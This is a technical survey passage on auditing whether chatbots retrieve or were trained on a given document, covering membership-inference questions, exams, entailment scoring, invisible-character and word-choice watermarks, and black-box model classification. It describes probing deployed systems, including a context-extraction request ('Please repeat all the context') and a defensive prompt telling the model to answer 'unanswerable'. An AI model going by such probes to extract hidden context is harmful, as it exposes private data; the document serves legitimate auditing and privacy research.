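Anderson and colleagues quote the document to the system and ask, yes or no, whether it appears in the context, meaning the passages that the search retrieved. Quoting the document also makes it easy to retrieve, because it brings the query's embedding very close to the document's. The search found more than 95% of the stored samples.

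The researchers used 10,000 patient questions from HealthCareMagic, a medical dataset, and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They put 8,000 of each into a store and kept the other 2,000 of each out. The embedding model MiniLM retrieved the four closest entries for each query. They tried five wordings of the question, and the table gives the best result for each combination of model and dataset.

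| Dataset | Model | "Yes" when stored | "Yes" when absent | ROC AUC with log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 0.99 |
| HealthCareMagic | Llama 3 8B | 95% | 20% | 0.96 |
| HealthCareMagic | Mistral 7B | 42% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Enron | Flan-UL2 | 100% | 56% | 0.96 |
| Enron | Llama 3 8B | 78% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Enron | Mistral 7B | 61% | 17% | 0.81 |

On the medical data, Llama is almost five times as likely to answer "yes" when the document is in the store as when it is not. Flan-UL2 is only 1.6 times as likely, so a "yes" from it is weak evidence. The false alarms may occur because the auditor's question contains the quoted text, which puts it in the model's input whether or not the search found it.

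The last column is for grey-box access, where the auditor can also see token probabilities. A model may answer "Yes" to two questions, with a probability of 99.9% for one and 90% for the other. The logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns these into 6.9 and 2.2, which are easy to tell apart. Anderson and colleagues trained an ensemble of 40 classifiers on such values, using samples they knew to be in or out of the store. Outside auditors rarely have samples they know are in the store, so they probably can't match the scores in this column.

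The direct question did much worse when Naseh and colleagues tried it on four other models. Its accuracy ranged from about 52% to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best results all came from Llama 3.1 8B. A detector built on GPT-4o also flagged all of these questions as attempts to probe the system.

### From yes/no questions to an exam

Naseh and colleagues ask about the document's content instead. GPT-4o writes a one-sentence description of the document and 30 yes/no questions about its details, and the auditor puts the description in front of each question to help the search. For a paper on robot sensors, one query mentions a compact magnetic proximity sensor for spherical robots and then asks whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the document and supplies the correct answers. The score is

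S = (1/n) Σ_i (1{answer i is correct} − λ · 1{answer i is "I don't know"})

The second term penalizes responses such as "I don't know", which systems often give when the document is missing. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

A model that guesses gets half of all yes/no questions right. Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, make guessing harder by setting an exam. DeepSeek-R1 writes 28 questions about the document: seven each of fill-in-the-blank, single choice, multiple choice with two correct options, and true/false. The questions ask about exact numbers and dates, names and technical terms, definitions, details such as titles and version numbers, and conditions that link one statement to another. A program grades the answers by matching patterns. If F, C, M and T are the shares of correct answers on the four kinds of question, the score is

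S = 31.2 F + 21.4 C + 30.0 M + 17.4 T

and a score of at least 62.2 counts as a sign that the document is in the store. Guan and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold on separate calibration data. A system that gets 5, 6, 4 and 7 of the seven questions right scores 75. One that guesses blindly, with four options per choice question, scores about 19.

They compared the exam with the 30 yes/no questions and two older tests, one that measures how closely an answer resembles the document and one in which the system must restore masked words. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the exam detected at least 82% of stored documents in every set-up, while none of the other tests exceeded 51%.

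### Checking answers against the document

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer questions and extracts more information from each answer. GPT-4.1-nano writes five open-ended questions about different parts of the document, and the auditor again adds a short description to each. She splits every answer into sentences and gives each sentence, along with the document, to a natural language inference model, which estimates whether the document entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

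An answer counts as a hit if entailment is the most likely of the three labels for at least one sentence. The score is the number of hits minus the number of refusals, divided by the total number of answers, so four hits and one refusal give (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

Entailment is a stricter test than similarity. In one example, the document was about flame retardants and the age at which girls start menstruating. One sentence in the answer stated only that the excerpts lacked detail on which of the chemicals mimic oestrogen. The answer's embedding had a similarity of 0.72 to the document's, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7, but the inference model gave that sentence only a 24% probability of entailment.

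The three question-based tests used the same collections of scientific and medical texts (NFCorpus, TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS), with 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each. The systems retrieved three documents per query in the main experiments. Naseh and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both tested Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Command-R 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Guan and colleagues replaced Phi-4 and Command-R with DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The main retriever was GTE for the yes/no questions, BGE for the exam and MPNet for entailment. The ranges in the table cover all twelve combinations of model and collection.

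| Test | Questions | ROC AUC | Stored documents detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (Naseh and colleagues) | 30 | 0.927 to 0.995 | 26% to 91% |
| Exam (Guan and colleagues) | 28 | 0.982 to 1.000 | 91% to 99.8% |
| Entailment (Nguyen and colleagues) | 5 | 0.757 to 0.991 | 31% to 91% |

Each row comes from the developers of that test. When the other two groups reran the yes/no questions, they got some higher detection rates and some lower ones. On TREC-COVID with Gemma 2 2B, the questions detected 26% of stored documents at a 1% false-positive rate in Naseh and colleagues' experiment and 53% in Guan and colleagues' rerun. On SCIDOCS with Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 67% and 41%, respectively, and Nguyen and colleagues' rerun detected none. Nguyen and colleagues had cut the number of questions to five, which probably explains the zero. Guessing gets all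 five right 3% of the time (1 in 32), so even requiring a perfect score may not keep false positives to 1%.

The entailment test's main advantage is therefore its cost. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that 30 yes/no questions cost 15 to 65 times as much as their five, depending on the model. The exam has the best reported results, but they give little reason to expect near-perfect separation on a commercial chatbot, because all three groups tested systems they had built themselves around models with at most 14 billion weights. A larger model can often answer more questions from its training alone, which raises b.

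### Ten questions about a memo

Suppose an auditor has an internal memo from the bank and wonders whether the public chatbot can search it. The memo tells advisers to offer the Harbour savings account first to anyone with more than £18,500, and gives pilot branches until 22 May to report to a manager named Ines Falk. The auditor writes ten questions about details like these, each with four options.

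Without the memo, the chatbot might answer 30% of the questions correctly, slightly better than guessing. Suppose that when the memo is in the store, the search finds it 90% of the time and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The expected score is 8.4 out of 10 with the memo in the store and 3 without it.

If the answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives the errors at each threshold.

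| Correct answers needed | False alarm when the memo is absent | Miss when the memo is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 20.6% |

Seven is a reasonable choice because a score of exactly seven is about 16 times as likely if the memo is in the store as if it is not. A score of six is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. Nguyen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that, for independent questions with equal probabilities, no rule detects more stored documents than counting correct answers does at the same false-positive rate.

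The answers may not be independent, though. If all ten queries begin with the same description of the memo, the search may find it every time or never. If it finds the memo for all ten in 90% of audits and for none in the rest, the miss rate at a threshold of seven rises from 6% to 11%. Varying the description between queries would reduce this dependence.

### The model already knew

Some of the memo's details may be public. If the chatbot can answer five of the ten questions correctly 90% of the time from its training alone, its expected score without the memo rises from 3 to 6, and the false-positive rate at a threshold of seven rises from 1% to 33%.

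Naseh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 23 of 30 questions about one document outside the store without any retrieved text. It could also answer most of their questions about TREC-COVID documents without retrieved text, but it did worse when the system gave it unrelated passages.

The simplest remedy is to ask the same model the questions without access to the store and drop those it answers correctly. If the auditor knows which model the chatbot uses, she can do this through the developer's own endpoint. In the example, five questions would remain. Requiring four correct answers then gives a false-positive rate of about 3% but misses the memo 18% of the time, so she should write replacements for the dropped questions.

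If the tester can't query the model separately, she can run the test on similar documents that are certainly not in the store and set the threshold from their scores. Naseh and colleagues assume the tester has such documents. If she used memos she had invented, she would set the threshold too low, because no model could have learned their details in training.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed retrieval but kept the questions as a control, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. They take this as confirmation that the signal comes from the retrieved documents. The control shows that nothing else separated the stored documents from the absent ones. But the AUC would be near 0.5 even if the model had memorized every document, because without retrieval it would answer questions about both groups equally well. The control therefore gives an auditor little reassurance about a single document.

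The bank might also have fine-tuned its model on the memo. The chatbot could then give details that the developer's version can't, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that it retrieved them from a document store.

### A similar document is in the store

A press release or a later draft of the memo could contain most of the same facts. In one of Naseh and colleagues' false alarms, the search returned one similar document for all 30 questions. For documents absent from the store, scores tended to rise with their similarity to the retrieved document once the embedding similarity passed about 0.9.

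Before their main experiment, the researchers removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from the collections. They needed to do this to know which documents were truly absent, but it makes the test easier than a real audit, because a company's store may well hold several versions of one text.

*DCMI* (2025) tries to cancel the influence of other documents by asking about the original text and then about a slightly altered copy. A system that confirms the original but rejects the altered copy is more likely to have the exact text, while one that confirms both is probably relying on text that is only roughly similar. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the method's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 and was close to chance with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model.

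An auditor can also ask about details that only one version contains, as the exam's questions on titles and version numbers do. For example, a press release is unlikely to include the memo's internal reference number. Whether the auditor needs to identify the exact version depends on the purpose of the audit. A publisher may object just as strongly to a lightly edited copy of its article, while someone tracing a leaked memo needs to know which version leaked.

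### The search missed the document

A low score can mean the search never found the document. The main safeguard is the description in front of each question. With it, the search found the stored document for an average of at least 93% of Naseh and colleagues' questions, even after the system had reworded them. In rare cases, the rewording changed a question's meaning, and the model answered incorrectly despite having the document.

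Systems also differ in how many passages they retrieve. Retrieving more passages makes the document more likely to be among them, but also gives the model more unrelated text to read. Naseh and colleagues' test became less accurate as the number grew, while the exam and the entailment test stayed roughly stable at up to 20 documents per query.

Many systems store documents in chunks, so a question about the memo's last paragraph may retrieve only the chunk containing the first. Spreading questions over the whole text, as the entailment test does, reduces the chance that failing to retrieve one chunk determines the result.

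A company could also make such tests less reliable by adding random noise to the similarity scores before the system picks its passages, as *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes. With enough noise, adding or removing any one document hardly changes the distribution of answers. This property, called differential privacy, limits how well any test based on those answers can work. But the noise sometimes replaces the best passages with worse ones, so answers would be less accurate.

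### The system refuses

If a model answers "I don't know" when asked about a document, the store may lack the document, or the company may have told the model not to discuss its sources. Anderson and colleagues tested such an instruction, which declared questions about the context illegal and told the model to answer "unanswerable". With this instruction, the share of stored documents that Llama 3 confirmed fell from 95% to 9% on the medical data.

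The defensive instruction unexpectedly made Flan-UL2 easier to audit. Its false-alarm rate fell from 61% to 2%, while it still answered "yes" for 67% of stored documents. Without the instruction, a "yes" was 1.6 times as likely for a stored document as for an absent one. With it, a "yes" was more than 30 times as likely.

Ordinary-looking questions avoid most refusals. Guan and colleagues found that three programs that screen for malicious input let through at least 99.7% of the exam questions. A screening model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family flagged 6% to 26% of the entailment test's questions, depending on the collection. Another detector, Mirabel, looks for queries unusually close to a single stored document. It flagged 45% to 99% of the same questions, but also 52% to 88% of harmless ones, so it would be hard to use on a public chatbot. If the system visibly refused the queries that Mirabel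 flagged, the refusals would be some evidence that a closely matching document was in the store.

Some companies might add random noise to the model's answers instead. When Nguyen and colleagues did this to Phi-4's output, the five-question version of the yes/no test fell to roughly chance, because the noise often destroyed the single word the test relied on. The entailment test's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.91 on NFCorpus, since a noisy answer can still contain a supported claim.

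All three question-based tests treat a refusal as evidence that the document is not in the store, so a system that refuses everything looks like one with an empty store. To check for this, the auditor can ask similar questions about a document the chatbot certainly uses, such as a help page it links to. If the chatbot refuses those too, its refusals about the memo are not evidence that the memo is absent.

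### When the auditor has no document

An auditor who suspects only that a chatbot searches some private collection has no details to ask about and no text to grade the answers against. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of lacking details by replacing their specific questions with general ones on the same topic, which lowered the AUC by 0.11 to 0.21. They still had the documents to check the answers against, so an auditor without them would do worse.

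Her question also changes from whether one text is present to whether the system has any source besides its training and instructions. She can ask about recent or internal matters and use a two-sample test to compare the answers with those of the same model without a store. A difference could also come from a system prompt, a fine-tune or ordinary web search, so she should include questions on which a private collection would not help.

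Token counts can help separate these explanations. If the endpoint reports the length of its input, as Grok's did in the 2026 election study, she can send questions of equal length on different subjects. A system prompt adds the same number of tokens each time, and a fine-tune adds none. Retrieved passages usually vary in length, so a count that changes with the subject suggests that the system is retrieving text.

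She can also ask the system to repeat its context, which might give her an actual passage to use as the known document in any of the tests above. But companies can easily screen for such requests, and the GPT-4o detector caught 93% of those ending "Please repeat all the context". The model may also invent a passage, just as it may invent a system prompt.

If she has comparable systems, some known to have access to the suspected collection and some known not to, she could instead check which group's answers are more like the chatbot's. Owners who expect their documents to be copied can also mark the text before they release it.

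## Marking documents in advance so that their use can be proved

To prove that a company used her text, a document owner has to show that the company's system would behave differently without it. If she suspects that the system retrieves her text from a document store, she can often approximate that comparison by querying the same model without the store. If she suspects that the company fine-tuned the model on her text, she needs a second model that the company trained on the same data without her text, and companies don't make such models.

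Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, express the problem as a false-positive rate. If T is the result of a test on model f and document x, the owner needs to know

Pr(T(f, x) is positive | the training left out x)

The probability is taken over all the models that the same training process could have produced without the document. Researchers can estimate it for small models by training many of them, but an outsider can't do this for a company's large model because she doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining would cost too much. The company can therefore always reply that its model would have given the same answers without her text.

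### Membership tests that detected dates

The usual substitute is to try the test on documents that were certainly not in the model's training data, often because they are newer than the model. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* how badly this can mislead. They examined Min-K% Prob, a grey-box test that averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. If a model was trained on the text, it should assign very low probabilities to fewer of the tokens.

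On WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia text from before and after 2023, the test had a ROC AUC of nearly 0.7 for the Pythia models. Maini and colleagues then compared Wikipedia text from Pythia's training data with text that Pythia's developers had randomly held back from the same collection, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. When they compared the held-back text with the post-2023 text, the AUC was 0.7 again. Pythia had trained on neither, so the test had been detecting the difference between older and newer articles.

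*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets that researchers had assembled in this way, using a classifier based only on which words a text contains, without querying a model. In all six, the classifier found strong differences between the supposed training texts and the others. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why so little signal remains without such differences. A model is typically trained on each text only once, among a huge number of others, and texts outside the training data share many phrases with those in it.

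An owner could instead compare her published articles with her unpublished drafts. Maini and colleagues developed a test of this kind for whole collections, which needs about 1,000 passages and grey-box access. It distinguished training text from held-back text in every part of Pythia's training data, without false positives. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that other websites may quote or discuss a published article, so a model can predict the article better than a draft even if the company left the article out of its training data.

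### What an audit can do without marks

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, test unmarked collections using only text. The auditor picks a position in a document, supplies everything before it and asks the model for the next token. She then asks again with excerpts from three similar documents in front. If the model has never seen the collection, the excerpts often help it. If it has memorized the document, they help less and may even disrupt a correct answer. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

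S = (right to wrong) / (right to wrong + wrong to right)

For one patent text in the training data of a small Pythia model, 11 predictions got worse and 2 got better, so S was 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, 1 prediction got worse and 10 got better, so S was 0.09.

Only about one prediction in ten changes. The auditor saves queries by choosing positions where the preceding words also occur in the excerpts. An audit of 16 positions in each of 100 documents, with two queries per position, takes at most 3,200 queries.

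On 11 open models, the AUC was 0.952 for whole collections but 0.780 for single documents. With thresholds meant to allow 5% false positives, the method detected 116 of 129 collections that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that were not. Six of those nine errors involved the same collection of 2025 patents, which the method flagged on more than half of the models. Owners of similarly formulaic texts shouldn't rely on the 5% figure.

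Most of the unseen collections were newer than the models, so dates could have influenced these results too. Lau and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 collections, which gave 56 altered models. The AUC for whole collections was 0.858, which dates can't explain. In this experiment, a simpler method reached an AUC of 0.935 with the same number of queries by counting how often the model predicted the next token correctly without any excerpts. An auditor who suspects a recent fine-tune might therefore start with this count, although a high count can also mean that the text is easy to predict.

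The method did poorly on commercial models. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that were probably in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, which made their scores meaningless. Lau and colleagues accept that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a company trained on specific data.

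### Invisible cues and replies

A random mark can supply the missing baseline. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later assigns that number a much higher probability than other nine-digit numbers, it was probably trained on the article. Because the publisher chose the number at random, the probabilities of the other numbers show what the model would assign to it without having trained on the article.

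That check requires token probabilities. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes marks that an auditor can detect from text alone. The marks use Unicode characters that are normally invisible, so the document looks unchanged.

Each mark has 32 of these characters, in eight groups of four, labelled A to H here. Groups A to E are the cue, and F to H are the reply. In a short document, the owner inserts groups A to D between words throughout the first half, repeating them in order, and does the same with E to H in the second half.

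To audit a model, the owner sends it the first half of the document, followed by the second half up to the first E. This prompt contains the whole cue and none of the reply. If the company fine-tuned the model on her marked documents, the model may continue with text that contains F, G and H. A program deletes the visible characters from the answer and checks whether the reply's 12 characters appear in the right order. She repeats this for each document, and the mark's score is the number of prompts that produce the reply.

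### Why 99 unused marks limit false alarms to 1 in 100

A high score would be weak evidence if the model also produced replies to marks it had never seen. To check for this, the owner obtains 100 random marks from a trusted third party. She draws one at random, puts it in all her documents and keeps the other 99 secret. During the audit, she runs the same prompts with each of the 100 marks. She accuses the company only if the published mark scores above zero and higher than all 99 others.

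Suppose the company never used her documents. The model may still have odd habits with invisible characters and produce some replies more readily than others. But nothing in its training depended on which mark she drew. At most one of the 100 marks can have the highest score, and the chance that she happened to draw that one is 1 in 100. If she accepts any of the top k places among K marks, the same argument gives

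false-positive rate ≤ k / K

Zhang, Das and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any model, even if the owner knows nothing about the rest of the training data. The bound doesn't apply to an ordinary article, because there aren't 99 other articles that she was equally likely to have published instead.

The guarantee depends on the owner drawing her mark fairly before publication. If she could choose her "published" mark after seeing the scores, she could pick the one that scored best and always appear to prove that her document was used. Li and colleagues therefore have her record a cryptographic commitment, which lets her prove later which mark she drew but prevents her from changing it.

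A test that uses 99 unused marks for comparison can't achieve a false-positive rate below 1 in 100, however clear the result. Reaching 1 in 1,000 requires 999 unused marks and ten times as many queries.

### How well the invisible marks work

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA adapters on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. They marked 40 of the 1,000 documents (4%), except for Mistral on blog posts, where they marked 60. They tested five marks for each of the six combinations of model and text type, and detected about 29 of the 30 (96.7%). With only 30 cases, a true detection rate as low as 83% would be compatible with this result. The unused marks never produced a reply in more than 100,000 prompts, so the observed false-positive rate was 0%.

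Marking too few documents has little effect on the model. Mistral gave the reply to 6% of prompts when the researchers marked 30 blog posts and to 28% when they marked 40. The share of marked documents seems to matter less than their number. When Li and colleagues added unmarked documents, the reply rate fluctuated but did not steadily fall, even as the marked share dropped to as little as 0.25%.

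The researchers also estimated the chance of missing a marked collection, assuming that each prompt succeeds or fails independently. For Mistral with 40 marked news articles, the estimate was about 1 in 10²⁵. Yet the same combination produced the clear failure among the 30 cases, in which the mark's reply never appeared. A model may fail to learn a particular mark, and then more prompts won't help. An owner with enough documents could use two marks on separate groups of them, though this would double the limit on false alarms to 2%.

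All these results come from fine-tuning with adapters. Li and colleagues warn that the marks may leave a weaker trace in a model's original training and in some kinds of full fine-tuning.

### A watermark in the choice of words

When a RAG system summarizes a passage, it will probably leave out any invisible characters. *Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the mark in the choice of words. The owner has a language model reword each document before publishing it. For each new token, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into favoured ("green") and other ("red") tokens, then adds 3.5 to the score of every green one. This multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 33. The reworded document therefore contains more green tokens than chance would produce, but only someone with the key can tell which tokens are green.

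If a chatbot retrieves the document, its answer will reuse some of the wording, and with it some of the extra green tokens. To test for this, the owner asks a question about each document and counts the green tokens in all the answers together. If a share γ of tokens would be green by chance, then G green tokens out of T give a score of

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

which measures the excess in standard deviations. Suppose half the tokens should be green, and the owner counts 560 in 1,000. The expected number is 500 and the standard deviation is √250, or 15.8, so z is 60/15.8, or about 3.8. Chance would produce such an excess about once in 13,000 audits. Jovanović and colleagues require a z of at least 4, or about once in 30,000, so this result would fall just short.

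In their experiments, a quarter of the tokens were green by chance. A single 400-token answer would need to be 33.7% green to reach a z of 4, but 100 such answers together would need to be only 25.9% green. The test can therefore succeed even when no single answer looks suspicious.

The owner has to ignore repeated phrases in the calculation, because counting the same few tokens many times would exaggerate the evidence. She also has to write her questions from the original documents. Jovanović and colleagues found that questions based on the watermarked versions greatly increased false positives, presumably because the answers picked up green wording from the questions.

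### Ward's results when other articles share the facts

Similar documents mislead question-based tests. To see whether they also mislead Ward, Jovanović and colleagues built a collection in which four language models each wrote an article from the same set of invented facts. In the harder version of the test, the store held 3,000 articles, including others with the same facts as the owner's 200.

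One method compared with Ward asks a single factual question per document. It made no errors when no other article contained the same facts. In the harder test, where other articles did, it gave a false positive every time the owner's articles were absent when run on Llama 3.1 70B with a system prompt instructing the model to protect its sources.

Ward made no errors in either version with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3.1 70B. When the articles were in the store, every p-value was below one in a billion. The false-alarm rate is harder to verify, because 60 tests with absent articles can't confirm a rate of 1 in 30,000. At least four of those 60 tests had p-values below 0.012, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The formula may therefore slightly overstate the evidence, although the lowest of these p-values, 0.0014, was still far above the threshold.

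The main experiments assumed that the search always finds the right articles. A real search using OpenAI's embeddings found the target article for 93.6% of questions, and Ward still made no errors.

### Choosing between the two marks

| | Invisible marks (Li and colleagues) | Ward (Jovanović and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
| Marked documents needed | About 40 to 60 | At most 80 |
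| Queries | About 4,000 for 40 short documents | One per document |
| Limit on false alarms | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 30,000, if the formula holds |
| Visible text | Unchanged | Reworded |

The 4,000 queries are 40 prompts for each of 100 marks. Ward needs no unused marks, because its baseline comes from the known share of green tokens.

Ordinary text cleaning removes few of the invisible marks. Li and colleagues ran 130 invisible characters through six pipelines that developers use to prepare training data, and only one pipeline removed any. It removed seven. File format matters more, since PDF files preserved at most 20 of the 130. On its website, ChatGPT returned only 32 when asked to repeat the characters, so an owner should choose ones that survive on the system she expects to audit.

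Paraphrasing destroyed every invisible mark, and so did translating the text into another language and back. A company that knows about the marks can delete the characters with a simple filter. Removing the marks can make the owner miss a real use of her text, but it can't create a false alarm.

Filters of this kind don't affect Ward, and its watermark has to survive some rewording anyway, since the chatbot answers in its own words. Ward still worked when Jovanović and colleagues prevented the model from copying any run of ten tokens from its sources. Rewriting every document before storing it would weaken the watermark further, though such watermarks generally survive moderate paraphrasing.

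This robustness requires changing the owner's wording. GPT-4o rated the reworded articles almost as highly as the originals (0.898 against 0.903), but a poet or a court reporter may not accept any change.

Neither mark proves conclusively how the company used the text. The audit prompt for an invisible mark contains half of the document, so a RAG system might retrieve the other half and copy the reply from it. Ward's trace could conceivably come from fine-tuning, although Jovanović and colleagues cite earlier work in which black-box detection of a watermark after fine-tuning required the marked text to make up 10% of the training data. If the owner has access to the same model without its document store, she can repeat the audit on it to tell fine-tuning from retrieval. Copies of the document also carry the mark, so a positive result doesn't show whether the company took the text from her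 website or from someone else's.

With either method, marking an archive today can only reveal the use of copies that companies collect from now on, because the copies already in circulation have no mark. If an owner suspects that a chatbot is searching her older articles, she can still ask it about their details. If she suspects training, Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend trying to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word, which it would almost never do unless it had trained on the text. But models rarely reproduce passages on request, so failing to obtain one is only weak evidence that the company didn't use it.

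## Classifying a system against a labelled collection: the method

Marks and exam questions both require the auditor to have the document. Suppose she suspects that the bank fine-tuned its chatbot on customers' complaints, but she has never seen them. She can gather n other systems, each labelled as fine-tuned on complaints or not, and put the same questions to them and to the chatbot. She then uses the answers to predict the chatbot's label. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm and colleagues, May 2026) sets out this method.

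The method needs only the text of the answers. Most of the work is in building the collection. Companies rarely disclose what they have changed, so the auditor will usually have to build the systems herself, by fine-tuning an open model many times or writing many system prompts.

### Models as points in space

The method represents each system as a point, so that systems with similar answers lie close together. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, used such points to predict facts about models. In one experiment they made 550 versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, each with an extra sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher in front of every question. Half of the sentences described his work in statistics and half his views on eugenics. The researchers asked every version 100 questions about Fisher.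 They then predicted how often each version would answer "yes" to another question, "Was RA Fisher great?", by using the figure for its nearest neighbour. The extra sentence works like a short hidden system prompt, and versions given the two kinds of sentence separated clearly along the main axis of the space.

A second experiment used 50 LoRA adapters, all trained on material from Yahoo! Answers. The training data for half of them included some questions about politics and government. Ten political questions sorted the adapters about as well as 50 questions on topics that none of the adapters had trained on. The rank correlation between an adapter's position and the amount of political material in its training data was 0.42 with political questions but 0.08 with unrelated questions, a value that chance could easily explain. The choice of questions therefore mattered a great deal, but Helm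 and colleagues had no way to identify good questions unless they already knew what they were looking for.

Random variation in the answers shifts the points. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the answers don't vary too much, the estimated layout approaches the true one as each system answers each question more times. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error after a limited number of repeats. The bound's main term is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the term takes four times as many answers. At a temperature of zero, one answer per question is enough in principle, but several of the newest commercial models don't accept that setting.

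### From answers to coordinates

In the 2026 experiments, each system answers at temperature zero with up to 128 tokens. A sentence-embedding model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers. The auditor then measures the distance between every pair of systems on each question.

The theory allows for systems that answer differently each time, so it needs a distance between two distributions of answers. One suitable choice is the energy distance:

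energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are the embeddings of two separate answers from one system, Y and Y′ are the embeddings of two from the other, and E is the average over all possible answers. The result is zero only if the two systems have the same distribution.

The 2024 method compared only average embeddings, so it can miss differences between systems. Suppose the embedding is a single number, and one system always produces 0 while another produces −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both average 0, but the energy distance between them is 2 × 1 − 0 − 1 = 1.

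At temperature zero, each system has one answer to each question, so the last two terms vanish, leaving a multiple of the ordinary distance between two embeddings. For their main results, however, Helm and colleagues used the square of this distance, which affects some of the numbers below.

The auditor averages these values over her m questions:

D²(f, f′) = (1/m) Σ_q d_q²(f, f′)

where d_q²(f, f′) is the squared distance between systems f and f′ on question q. Classical multidimensional scaling then finds coordinates for the systems whose distances match D as closely as possible. In the experiments it kept 8 or 10 coordinates per system. Finally, a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, learns from the labelled points and predicts the label of the suspect.

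### Three chatbots and two questions

Suppose the auditor has three banking chatbots. She knows that one is neutral and that another promotes the bank's own products, and she wants to classify the third. She asks all three which savings account to open and what compound interest is. They explain compound interest in identical words.

| Pair | Squared distance, savings question | Squared distance, interest question | Average (D²) | D |
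|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and promoter | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Neutral and suspect | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Promoter and suspect | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

To find the coordinates, she writes the averages as a three-by-three table with zeros on the diagonal and centres it:

S_ij = −½ (D²_ij − mean of row i − mean of column j + mean of the whole table)

For the neutral chatbot paired with itself, the row and column means are both 0.247 and the overall mean is 0.173, so S is −½ (0 − 0.247 − 0.247 + 0.173) = 0.16. Each entry of S is the product of two systems' coordinates, so the neutral chatbot is √0.16 = 0.4 from the centre. In larger cases, the coordinates come from the eigenvectors of S, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

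One coordinate is enough here. The neutral chatbot is at −0.4, the suspect at 0.1 and the promoter at 0.3. The suspect is closer to the promoter, so a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it promotional. If the auditor had asked only about compound interest, all three systems would be at the same point, and she could only guess.

The classification is unreliable when there is only one labelled system of each kind. The suspect system might resemble the promoter only because both run on the same underlying model.

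### The discriminative factorization

Helm and colleagues formalize the difference between the savings question and the interest question by splitting every distance into parts:

d_q²(f, f′) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(f, f′), for ℓ = 1, …, r

They call this the discriminative factorization. Each ℓ is a direction in which systems can differ. The weight α_ℓ(q), between 0 and 1, depends only on the question and measures how strongly the question reveals differences in that direction. The nonnegative term φ_ℓ(f, f′) depends only on the two systems and measures how much they differ in that direction. The rank r is the smallest number of directions that reproduces all the distances.

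The auditor needs only one direction for the three chatbots. The savings question has a weight of 1 and the interest question a weight of 0, and φ is 0.98, 0.50 and 0.08 for the three pairs. If the chatbots also differed in how readily they helped customers complain, the auditor might need a second direction. A question about making a complaint could then have a weight of 0 on the first direction and 1 on the second, and a question about a disappointing savings rate could have some weight on both.

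Such a factorization always exists, because r can equal the number of possible questions, with a separate direction for each. But it is useful only when r is small. Helm and colleagues expect this to be common, since a particular fine-tune, prompt or document store probably changes a model's answers in a few related ways and leaves the rest unchanged.

The questions with zero weight in a direction form its zero set. The zero-set probability, ρ, is the chance that a question drawn at random from the auditor's pool is in that set. With one savings question and one interest question in the pool, ρ is 0.5.

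If she draws m questions independently, they all miss a given direction with probability ρ^m. With r directions, the probability of missing at least one is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most rρ^m if ρ stands for the largest of them. Helm and colleagues prove that

Pr(no classifier beats chance) ≤ rρ^m + γ(n)

where γ(n) shrinks to zero as the number of labelled systems grows. With r = 5 and ρ = 0.7, the first term is 0.14 for ten questions and 0.004 for twenty.

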